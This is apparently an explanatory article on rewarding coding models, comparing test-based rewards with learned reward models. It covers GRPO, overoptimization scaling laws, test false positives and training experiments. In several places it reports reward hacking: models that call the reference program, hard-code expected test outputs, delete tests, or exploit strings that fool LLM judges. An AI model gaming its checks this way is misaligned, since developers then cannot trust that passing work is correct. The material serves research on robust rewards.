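# Test-execution rewards and learned rewards for coding agents as tasks become open-ended

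## Two ways to reward a coding model, and what it means for a reward to scale

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Programming suits reinforcement learning well because a program, unlike an essay, can be run to see what it does.

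A coding model's reward usually comes either from running its program against a set of tests or from a neural network that grades its work. Developers disagree about which to rely on as training runs grow longer and tasks move from short exercises to the loosely worded requests that working programmers get.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, because it chooses the actions, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. For a contest problem, a rollout is one long answer. A coding agent is a model that works inside a code repository with tools, and its rollout includes every command and edit up to the final version of the code.

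A common form of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The policy first makes a group of G separate attempts at the same task. A grader assigns each attempt i a reward r_i. For mathematics and code this can be as crude as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is how Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes DeepSeek's scheme. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt:

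$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, r̄, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s_r. Attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely. Two mechanisms restrain changes to the policy. A clipping rule removes the gain from changing an attempt's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, and a penalty term grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-AI used groups of sixteen attempts and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit its total size.

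Suppose four of sixteen attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.87. If all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no learning signal from the task.

The loop therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is fine as long as the successes are real. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips, describes a case where they were not. Its early, smaller models often could not write a working program, and some attempts called the reference program they were supposed to replace. Those were probably the only attempts in their groups to earn any reward, so the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Earning reward without accomplishing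 the intended task is called reward hacking.

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on where r_i comes from.

### One request, two graders

Suppose a small firm runs a web application for managing orders, and its owner asks a coding agent to let customers export their data.

A computer calculates an execution-verified reward by running the code, usually against tests. For the export feature, a test might log in as a customer with three orders, request the export, and check that a file comes back with a header line and three rows. Another might log in as a second customer and check that the first customer's orders do not appear. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Unless a test is flaky, the same code gets the same reward every time, and tidy comments don't affect it.

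Tests catch only the faults they check for. The export may time out for a customer with 200,000 orders, a comma in a company name may shift every later column one place to the right, or the button may sit in a menu that customers never open. Code with any of these faults can still pass, making it a false positive, a wrong solution that the tests accept. Tests can also produce a false negative by rejecting a right solution. For example, they may look for the file at an address ending in "/export" when the agent, which was never told the address, chose "/download". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes similar mismatches in real training data, including tasks whose tests require a typo in the output and others whose instructions refer to a private Slack discussion.

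A learned reward comes from a neural network that scores the code or the whole rollout. If developers have trained the network for this job on labelled or compared examples, it is a reward model. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one for bug fixing. It takes in the full transcript of a rollout and answers with a single token, YES for solved or NO for unsolved. Its score is the share of probability that falls on YES. With l_y and l_n as the log probabilities of the two answers,

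$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

which is a number between 0 and 1. The network never runs the code.

An LLM judge does a similar job without special training. It is a general language model prompted to give a score, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The criteria for the export feature might include whether the button is easy to find, whether the new code reuses the application's existing file-writing functions, and whether the design will handle large accounts.

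Such graders can credit qualities that tests don't check, but they can also pass plausible code that doesn't work. Running the program would expose a library missing from the server, or a time-zone error that moves late-evening orders to the next day, but a grader reading the code can easily miss these problems. The policy also writes the text that the network scores, so it can learn to raise the score without improving the export. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using judges that worked from source code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code.

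Test results have a different weakness: they are coarse. Shum and colleagues object that a pass/fail signal cannot separate two successful rollouts, or two failed ones, whereas a learned score can. In the loop above, sixteen failed exports produce sixteen zeros and no update, while a reward model would still rank them, so learning could continue. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. If eight failures score 0.02 and the other eight score 0.04, their advantages are −1 and +1, exactly what eight failures and eight full successes would get. Whether the update helps then depends on whether the 0.02 gap reflects a real difference in quality.

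Some judges also run code. For whole repositories, the Qwen Team used an agent that writes and runs its own tests before giving a score. This is still a learned reward, because a network determines what to check and how much each failure counts.

A hybrid reward combines test results with a learned score, and how it combines them matters. If the reward is half test result and half judge's score, a good-looking export that fails its tests but gets 0.9 from the judge earns 0.45. In a group where every attempt fails, that may well be enough for training to make such an export more likely. A gate prevents this by counting the judge's score only once the tests pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, gives the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the code has run successfully. The survey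 recommends the same order wherever tests exist. The drawback is that the model again learns nothing from a group of sixteen failures.

### Three meanings of "scale"

Scaling a reward can mean optimizing a model further against it, using it on more tasks, or using it on bigger and vaguer tasks. A reward may do well on one of these and badly on another.

More optimization means more training steps on the same tasks. This tends to raise the measured reward, but the work may stop improving. Training past that point is called overoptimization. Researchers have studied mathematically when to expect it, and they look for it with held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to check its work. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI trained for thousands of steps on problems that fixed rules could check, but stopped after hundreds on tasks without a reliable signal.

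Adding more tasks graded by tests takes work, because each one needs a repository that runs with all its dependencies and tests that fit the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team builds such tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose to a project. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the repository to its earlier state, and requires the tests to fail before the fix and pass after it. This produces many tasks, but only from pull requests that include usable tests. Shum and colleagues also say that the need for good tests limits how much code can be used for training.

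Running the tests also takes time. DeepSeek-AI attributed its R1 model's modest gains on software engineering to long evaluation times, which had kept it from applying much reinforcement learning to those tasks. Once trained, a reward model can score another rollout with very little time or compute, but the training itself takes both, as does retraining if the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

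Longer tasks and less specified tasks cause different problems for test-based rewards. A large request affects more behaviour than anyone is likely to have written tests for, and a vague request leaves unclear what the tests should check. A task is open-ended if nobody has fully written down its requirements, so no fixed test suite can determine whether the agent completed it.

### From contest problem to product work

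Openness comes in degrees, and the export feature can take a form at each of them.

Contest problems are at the closed end of the range, where the problem statement contains the whole requirement. For example, the task might be to write a function that turns a list of orders into the text of a file, in an exactly specified format, within two seconds. DeepSeek-AI trained on 17,000 such algorithm problems, with hidden tests for both correctness and speed. Tests take little effort here, but somebody still has to make them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a workaround for 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose tests are not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The developers then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that known incorrect submissions failed.

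A bug fix with tests is a somewhat looser task. For example, customers report that the export drops the last row, and the agent has to find the fault using their report and the repository. Its fix counts as correct if it passes the tests from the real fix. Masud and colleagues class both kinds of task as executable, but the test oracle (a procedure that decides whether a result is right) takes few resources for writing short programs and many for resolving issues in a repository. The required behaviour is narrow, yet the report may not describe all of it. The Qwen Team points out that the intent behind a fix can depend on offline discussions, project habits or what the maintainers expect.

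An agent may also be asked to write a whole repository from a specification, such as an export service that other programs can call, with given formats and functions. The specification defines the service's external behavior and leaves the implementation to the agent. Covering every feature and corner case can easily take hundreds of tests, according to *The Verification Horizon*, and each implementation has corner cases of its own that someone writing tests before seeing the code cannot anticipate. For example, an export that sends rows one at a time can stop halfway through a file, while one that assembles the whole file first can run out of memory.

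The owner's original request is an open-ended task, like interface and product work. "Let customers export their data" doesn't specify the file format, where the button goes or how to handle cancelled orders, and the owner may not have an opinion on any of these until they see a version that gets them wrong. A web page's code can run without errors while the page still looks broken. The Qwen Team also studied records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant, in which an engineer might judge the work with a remark like "no, revert it" or by repeating the request in other words.

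### The dispute

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using a neural reward model to train R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone. Such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process", and retraining it "needs additional training resources" and "complicates the whole training pipeline". Only the first reason concerns the effect of more optimization. In 2024, DeepSeek-AI had used a learned reward model to train its programming model DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

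A longer version of the paper includes a clear example of overoptimization. When DeepSeek-AI trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. However, this reward model graded general helpfulness, and one trained to grade code might have remained useful for longer. DeepSeek-AI still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests when training the final R1, along with fixed rules for mathematics and code.

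In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that any checker only approximates what the person wanted, and compares checkers by how well they scale, how much of the intent they capture and how well they resist gaming. Unit tests scale and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of the intent. LLM judges scale and capture more of it, but a policy that keeps getting stronger can exploit them. Human experts capture the intent and are hard to fool, but there are far too few of them. On this view, DeepSeek-AI got a robust reward by limiting itself to problems whose intent tests could express, which isn't possible for long software projects.

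Each side accepts much of the other's argument. DeepSeek-AI calls reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge. The Qwen Team chose not to distil its engineers' feedback into a reward model, reasoning that a stronger policy would exploit the gap between that model and what users want. Much therefore depends on whether learning from test-graded bug fixes also makes a policy better at handling the owner's vague request. If it does, tests do not have to cover the most open-ended tasks. If it does not, those tasks need some learned reward, despite its weaknesses.

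The two kinds of reward are not independent, which complicates the dispute. Shum and colleagues labelled the training data for their reward model by running tests, counting a rollout as solved if it passed the tests that had failed on the original bug, so their model predicts test results. The Qwen Team checked its repository-grading agent against the repositories' own test suites. Test-based rewards also rely on language models. A language model wrote the input generators for DeepSeek's contest tests, and the Qwen Team uses an LLM judge to filter out tasks whose tests do not match their instructions. A reward model that learns from very many test results may average out their random errors, but it also learns any systematic gap in them. If no export test in the training data ever used a large account, then exports that time out on large accounts are labelled "solved", and the reward model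 learns to give them high scores.

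## What theory predicts when tests or reward models are optimised

A grader's mistakes do little damage if developers only use it to check finished work. Once they train against it, the policy moves towards whatever earns reward, and work that the grader wrongly accepts can earn as much as correct work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers have worked out some of the mathematics for both learned rewards and tests, and the predictions are similar: random errors mostly waste effort, and the damage comes from errors that the policy can learn to produce.

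### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an effect that others had often seen but not carefully quantified. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model defined what counted as a good answer. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

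They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any further training. The alternative was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the policy had moved from where it started:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

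Here π_init is the starting policy and π the optimized one. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over answers that π writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under π than under π_init. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 5.9 and 60,000 samples about 10. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

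$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy, so it is zero at d = 0. The constants α and β are fitted to data and differ between the two methods and across proxies. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold very close to the start.

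If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (values chosen only for illustration), the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls back to its starting value at about 200 billion. Best-of-n selection therefore rarely gets far past the peak. Training can get far past it because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

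Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the trend was less regular, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

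Gao and colleagues explain α and β by different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimization then partly selects for lucky noise, and if the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score never falls, though, unless the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to failures of this kind outside the training data.

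### Later tests of the curves

These results are from 2022, on GPT-3 models, and the "true" reward was itself a neural network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgement of which answer was better replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

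Gao and colleagues had left open how the attainable gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took this up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model, where answers have independent, normally distributed quality, they proved that the gain over the starting policy can grow no faster than

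$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

up to constants, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization has no information left to use. Their experiments raised M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. In the bare formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-n selection and an idealized substitute for reinforcement learning, so they don't show what happens over a real training run.

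Something like the falling end of the curve also appears in code. Shum and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 attempts at a bug fix. As the number of attempts grew, the choices generally improved with models trained on more than 20,000 rollouts but got worse with some trained on fewer than 5,000. More attempts make it more likely that one is unlike anything in the training data, and a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to make the final choice wrong.

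### What resampling does to a test suite

A test suite is a proxy for correctness, as a reward model is, so it isn't obvious why optimising against it would avoid the same problems. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and pass the tests, 2% are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. Then 10 of every 12 passing attempts are correct, or 83%.

If the model makes several attempts and submits one that passes, it submits a right answer 53% of the time with 8 attempts and 83% with 50. Further attempts don't raise that figure, because they make it more likely that some program passes, not that a passing program is right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives impose such a ceiling whatever the computing budget. On two sets of short Python problems, weaker models also had more false positives, so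 resampling a weak model could not bring it level with a sufficiently strong one. When wrong submissions were penalised, the net benefit eventually fell as attempts increased, and the best number of attempts was often below 10.

The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose that on a harder task only 0.1% of attempts are right, while 2% are still wrong but pass. Then only 1 in 21 passing attempts is right, which is under 5%, even though the tests let through no more wrong attempts than before.

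### When errors are harmless

Those figures, which make tests look of little use on hard tasks, apply to selecting a finished program rather than training a policy. Under one assumption, training can still work when the reward has a lot of error.

Let c be 1 if a solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the test reward, also 1 or 0. Call the false-positive rate a, the chance that a wrong solution passes, and the false-negative rate b, the chance that a right one fails. Assume that both rates are the same for every solution, whatever it contains. A wrong solution then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. Both cases fit in one line:

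$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c$$

A policy that is right with probability s therefore has an expected reward of a + (1 − a − b)s. For two policies with success rates s₁ and s₂, the difference in expected reward is

$$(1 - a - b)(s_1 - s_2)$$

so the better policy earns more whenever a + b is below 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a policy that is right 30% of the time earns 0.31 on average and one that is right 50% of the time earns 0.45. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14, but the order is correct. At a + b = 1 the reward carries no information, and above 1 it favours the worse policy.

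Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation and use it to correct the training update when developers can estimate the error rates. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes the constant a and leaves the signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of training that, while J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that slower learning means a worse final model when the number of training steps is fixed, and that a penalty on divergence can also lower the level at which training settles. They also report that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

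### How exploitation breaks the independence

In both worked examples b is 0 and a is about 2%, so J is about 0.98. By the formula, the reward on the harder task is almost perfect, even though more than 95% of the solutions that pass are wrong.

The puzzle comes from assuming that errors don't depend on a program's content. Every wrong program then has a 2% chance of passing each time it is tested, so over many attempts right programs earn far more than any particular wrong one. But real tests are mostly deterministic, so a wrong program that passes once will usually pass every time. The 2% is then the share of attempts that are wrong but pass because of a gap in the tests, and each of these earns exactly what a right program earns. On the harder task they are also twenty times as common as right programs, so the policy has far more chances to learn from them.

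To allow for this, write a(y) for the chance that a wrong program y passes, and π(y) for the probability that the policy writes it. Assuming that right programs always pass, the expected reward becomes

$$\sum_{\text{right } y} \pi(y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{wrong } y} \pi(y)\,a(y)$$

The old rate a was the average of a(y) over the wrong programs that the policy wrote. Training can raise this average by making programs with a(y) = 1 more likely.

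A policy that is right in 30% of attempts, and passes in 2% of its wrong ones, earns an average reward of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314. A second policy has learned to recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs. It does this in 60% of attempts, is right in 5% and fails in the rest, so it earns 0.65, more than the first policy, although it is right far less often. For this second policy, a (the share of wrong attempts that pass) is 63%, but a + b is still below 1. Checking that condition for each policy separately therefore doesn't ensure that the better policy earns more, because the ranking argument assumes that a is the same for both.

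Cai and colleagues state that when errors depend on what the answer contains, their formulas correct only for an average error rate and leave some bias. The Qwen Team connects this to reward hacking, which *The Verification Horizon* defines as a false positive that the agent actively seeks.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the distinction on arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained model got 85.6% of problems right with a clean checker but 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python". When the trigger for wrong acceptance was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Theamount of damage depended on how often the starting policy produced the trigger and how much reward the policy gained by doing so.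 Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the damage well.

Gaps in tests don't always lead models to exploit them more as training continues. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on short programming problems whose weak tests rewarded false positives in 8.82% of rollouts. Close to half of these were genuinely wrong code, but their share did not grow during training, probably because each gap was specific to one problem. Learning that a particular sorting exercise has no test for an empty list doesn't help with the next exercise, whereas a way to read the expected outputs helps with all of them.

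### Sparse rewards and interacting features

Larger tasks weaken test rewards even if the policy never looks for a gap. Only groups with both a pass and a failure produce an update. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, their share among groups of G attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

If a policy has a 1% success rate on a task, a group of 8 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or about 8%, of including both successes and failures. The other 92% of groups only use up computing time. Success rates this low are easy to reach on long tasks. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes a 44-step task in about 1% of attempts.

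False positives make this worse. On the harder task from before, where 0.1% of attempts are right and 2% are wrong but pass, about 16% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure. In roughly 19 out of 20 of those groups, every passing attempt is wrong. If the tests had no gaps, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a success, so the policy would get almost no signal. The gaps give it a signal more often, but mostly by rewarding wrong programs.

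Large tasks also have more behaviour to test, because features that work separately can fail together. For example, exporting and cancelling orders may each work, but an export made after a cancellation may still count the cancelled order in its total. When an application grows from ten features to a hundred, the number of feature pairs rises from 45 to 4,950. If the team writes ten tests per feature, the number of tests rises only from 100 to 1,000. The number of groups of three features grows even faster than the number of pairs, from 120 to 161,700.

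These counts overstate how much testing is needed, because most features never affect each other and one test can exercise many pairs. A good programmer will also guess where bugs are likely. But the guess has to cover the programs that a policy will write after thousands of training steps, and those may fail in places where a human programmer's code would not.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

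Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect reward is completely safe to optimize. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions, one true and one a proxy (this J has nothing to do with the error-rate factor above). The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

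In other words, some change of policy improves one reward and worsens the other.

In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Leaving out the kitchen can create ties but never reverses the owner's ranking. Their rule of thumb is that omitting details is safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single one that remains. A test suite for a large application will rarely meet that standard, because it omits so many details.

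The safe case disappears when the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy's scale and the owner's. One that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy's scale but 1 on the owner's, so the proxy ranks the two the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the available policies include every small variation around some policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions increase in different directions, there is always some direction in which one rises while the other falls.

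Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite, but that exception probably doesn't help here, because training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. Within those limits, it applies to both test suites and reward models.

The result is also limited by its definition of a hackable reward, which counts any reversal that a policy could exploit, even one that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues themselves call this definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser one from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A test suite that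 misses the comma in a company name can easily avoid being hackable in this sense, but a suite that the agent can overwrite probably can't, because the agent can earn full reward by deleting the tests, without producing any working software.

### The argument for tests

Even if both kinds of reward have exploitable errors, tests may be the better choice because developers can find and fix errors in tests more easily. A given suite accepts the same wrong programs each time it runs. Someone who finds one of these programs can read the tests, see what they fail to check and add a test for it. If the reward requires every test to pass, the new test only takes reward away from programs that fail it.

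A frozen reward model also gives the same rollout the same score every time. But nobody can tell from its weights which rollouts it will misjudge, and the policy keeps producing rollouts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Retraining the reward model to correct one error can change its scores on other rollouts.

Some evidence supports this difference. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, false positives came mostly from a few problems, and repairing 18 of 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which repairs to a learned judge were less complete. Researchers found short strings that made an LLM judge approve wrong answers, and trained the judge to reject those strings. This prevented the training collapses they had seen before, but a new search found other strings that still fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and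 31% of the time.

Adding tests doesn't always work either, especially when a model writes them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a reward that counts how many generated tests a program passes. Let p_u be the chance that a generated test is correct, p₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. They assume that right programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. As the number of tests grows, a right program becomes certain to outscore a wrong one exactly when

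$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

Suppose 70% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then μ = 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, and more tests help. But if the model never writes a test for an account with 200,000 orders, an export that fails only on accounts that large will pass every correct test. In that case p₀₁ is 1, μ is zero or negative, and a thousand more tests from the same model won't expose the fault.

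Developers can repair reward models too, by collecting fresh judgements of the policy's latest work and retraining. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining k times at equal distances raises the final gold score by β_RL · d · log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and retraining doesn't reduce the loss from random noise. Retraining also requires extra resources and adds complexity, both of which DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid.

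*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward, including tests, stays effective as a policy improves. If so, tests and reward models should be compared by how much work it takes to repair a test suite or retrain a reward model, and how soon each needs it. Tests have a clear advantage for a function with ten behaviours. But for an application with a hundred interacting features, someone has to find which of several thousand combinations the policy got wrong before they can repair the suite.

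### What experiments have to settle

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to answers to general instructions. A reward model trained on test results to grade code will have its own values, so their curves can't be used to locate its peak. The peak would do no harm if it lay beyond the length of any practical training run.

For tests, the main unknown is whether a policy finds correct programs before it finds a reusable way to pass without them. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended the mathematics of random errors to exploitable ones in GRPO-style training. The experiments that might fill this gap are also narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most use mathematical tasks.

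For simplicity, the worked examples also kept false positives at 2% as the task became harder. On a longer task, the rate could fall because an attempt has to get more things right to pass, or rise because there are more untested combinations in which a passing program can be wrong. Researchers have begun to measure this by comparing results on the tests an agent can see with results on held-out tests.

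## Training experiments on short programming problems

The two kinds of reward are easiest to compare on contest problems and single-function exercises. These problems are easy to test, so researchers can train the same starting model on the same problems and change only the reward. Three such comparisons from 2024 to 2026 differ on which reward works better, and much of the difference seems to come from the quality of the tests.

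### DeepSeek's two choices

DeepSeek-AI had tests for every programming prompt when it trained its 2024 programming model, but it didn't use their results directly as the reward. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* that some prompts had too few tests to cover the whole requirement, so a pass or fail could be noisy. They instead trained a reward model on the test results, and argue that it is more robust and generalizes better than the raw signal.

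A reward model trained on test results could work better than the raw results because it learns from many problems at once. If programs that mishandle an empty list fail on problems whose tests include one, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to the same mistake on problems whose tests don't. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, the policy trained with the reward model did clearly better than the one trained on raw results. The only evidence for this comparison is a chart, and the text gives no scores. DeepSeek-AI used the reward model in all its later experiments for that release.

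DeepSeek-AI went back to test results for R1 because of the risk of reward hacking. The two decisions may be compatible. DeepSeek-AI generated extra contest tests for R1, which addressed its main complaint from 2024, and the much longer run would have given the policy more time to learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### AceCoder's six runs

*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison with full results. Its dataset began as 124,000 Python exercises from existing collections. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one as a structured question and proposed about 20 tests. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote a solution to each question. The researchers deleted every test that this solution failed, then every question with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests, or about 16 per question.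 The filter checked only that the two models agreed on the answer, so it could miss mistakes they shared.

To train a reward model, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and ran the tests on them. They then formed about 300,000 pairs. The better program in each pair, y⁺, had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the worse one, y⁻, by more than 40 percentage points. For a question x, training minimized

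$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where R is the reward model's score. The loss shrinks as the better program's score rises above the other's.

There were six training runs, one for each combination of three starting models and two rewards. The test reward was simply pass or fail. The table shows five of the nine benchmark scores, each the percentage of problems solved, and the average of all nine. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python exercises with extra tests. The BigCodeBench columns cover its full set in two prompt formats.

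| Starting model | Reward | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, completion | BigCodeBench, instruction | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 73.2 | 67.7 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 29.0 | 49.6 |
| | reward model | 77.4 | 71.2 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| | tests | 77.4 | 68.3 | 46.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | none | 53.0 | 62.9 | 45.8 | 40.2 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
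| | reward model | 75.6 | 67.2 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| | tests | 78.0 | 69.3 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | none | 86.0 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| | reward model | 84.1 | 72.8 | 50.4 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| | tests | 84.8 | 71.7 | 50.9 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 55.9 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, with the reward model produced an average score 0.6 points higher than training it with test rewards, because of a 2.9-point lead on both versions of MBPP. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which already had instruction training for code, test rewards produced the higher average by 0.6 points, mostly because of a 4.1-point lead on the hard completion problems in BigCodeBench. Neither reward improved this model much, and both lowered its HumanEval scores.

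Differences this small mean little with only one run per combination. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points.

The clear result came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Training it with test rewards led to higher scores than training it with the reward model on all nine measures, by 3.2 points on average and by 6.7 on the full set of BigCodeBench completion problems. Training with the reward model also lowered four of the nine scores from where they started. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but their results don't establish it.

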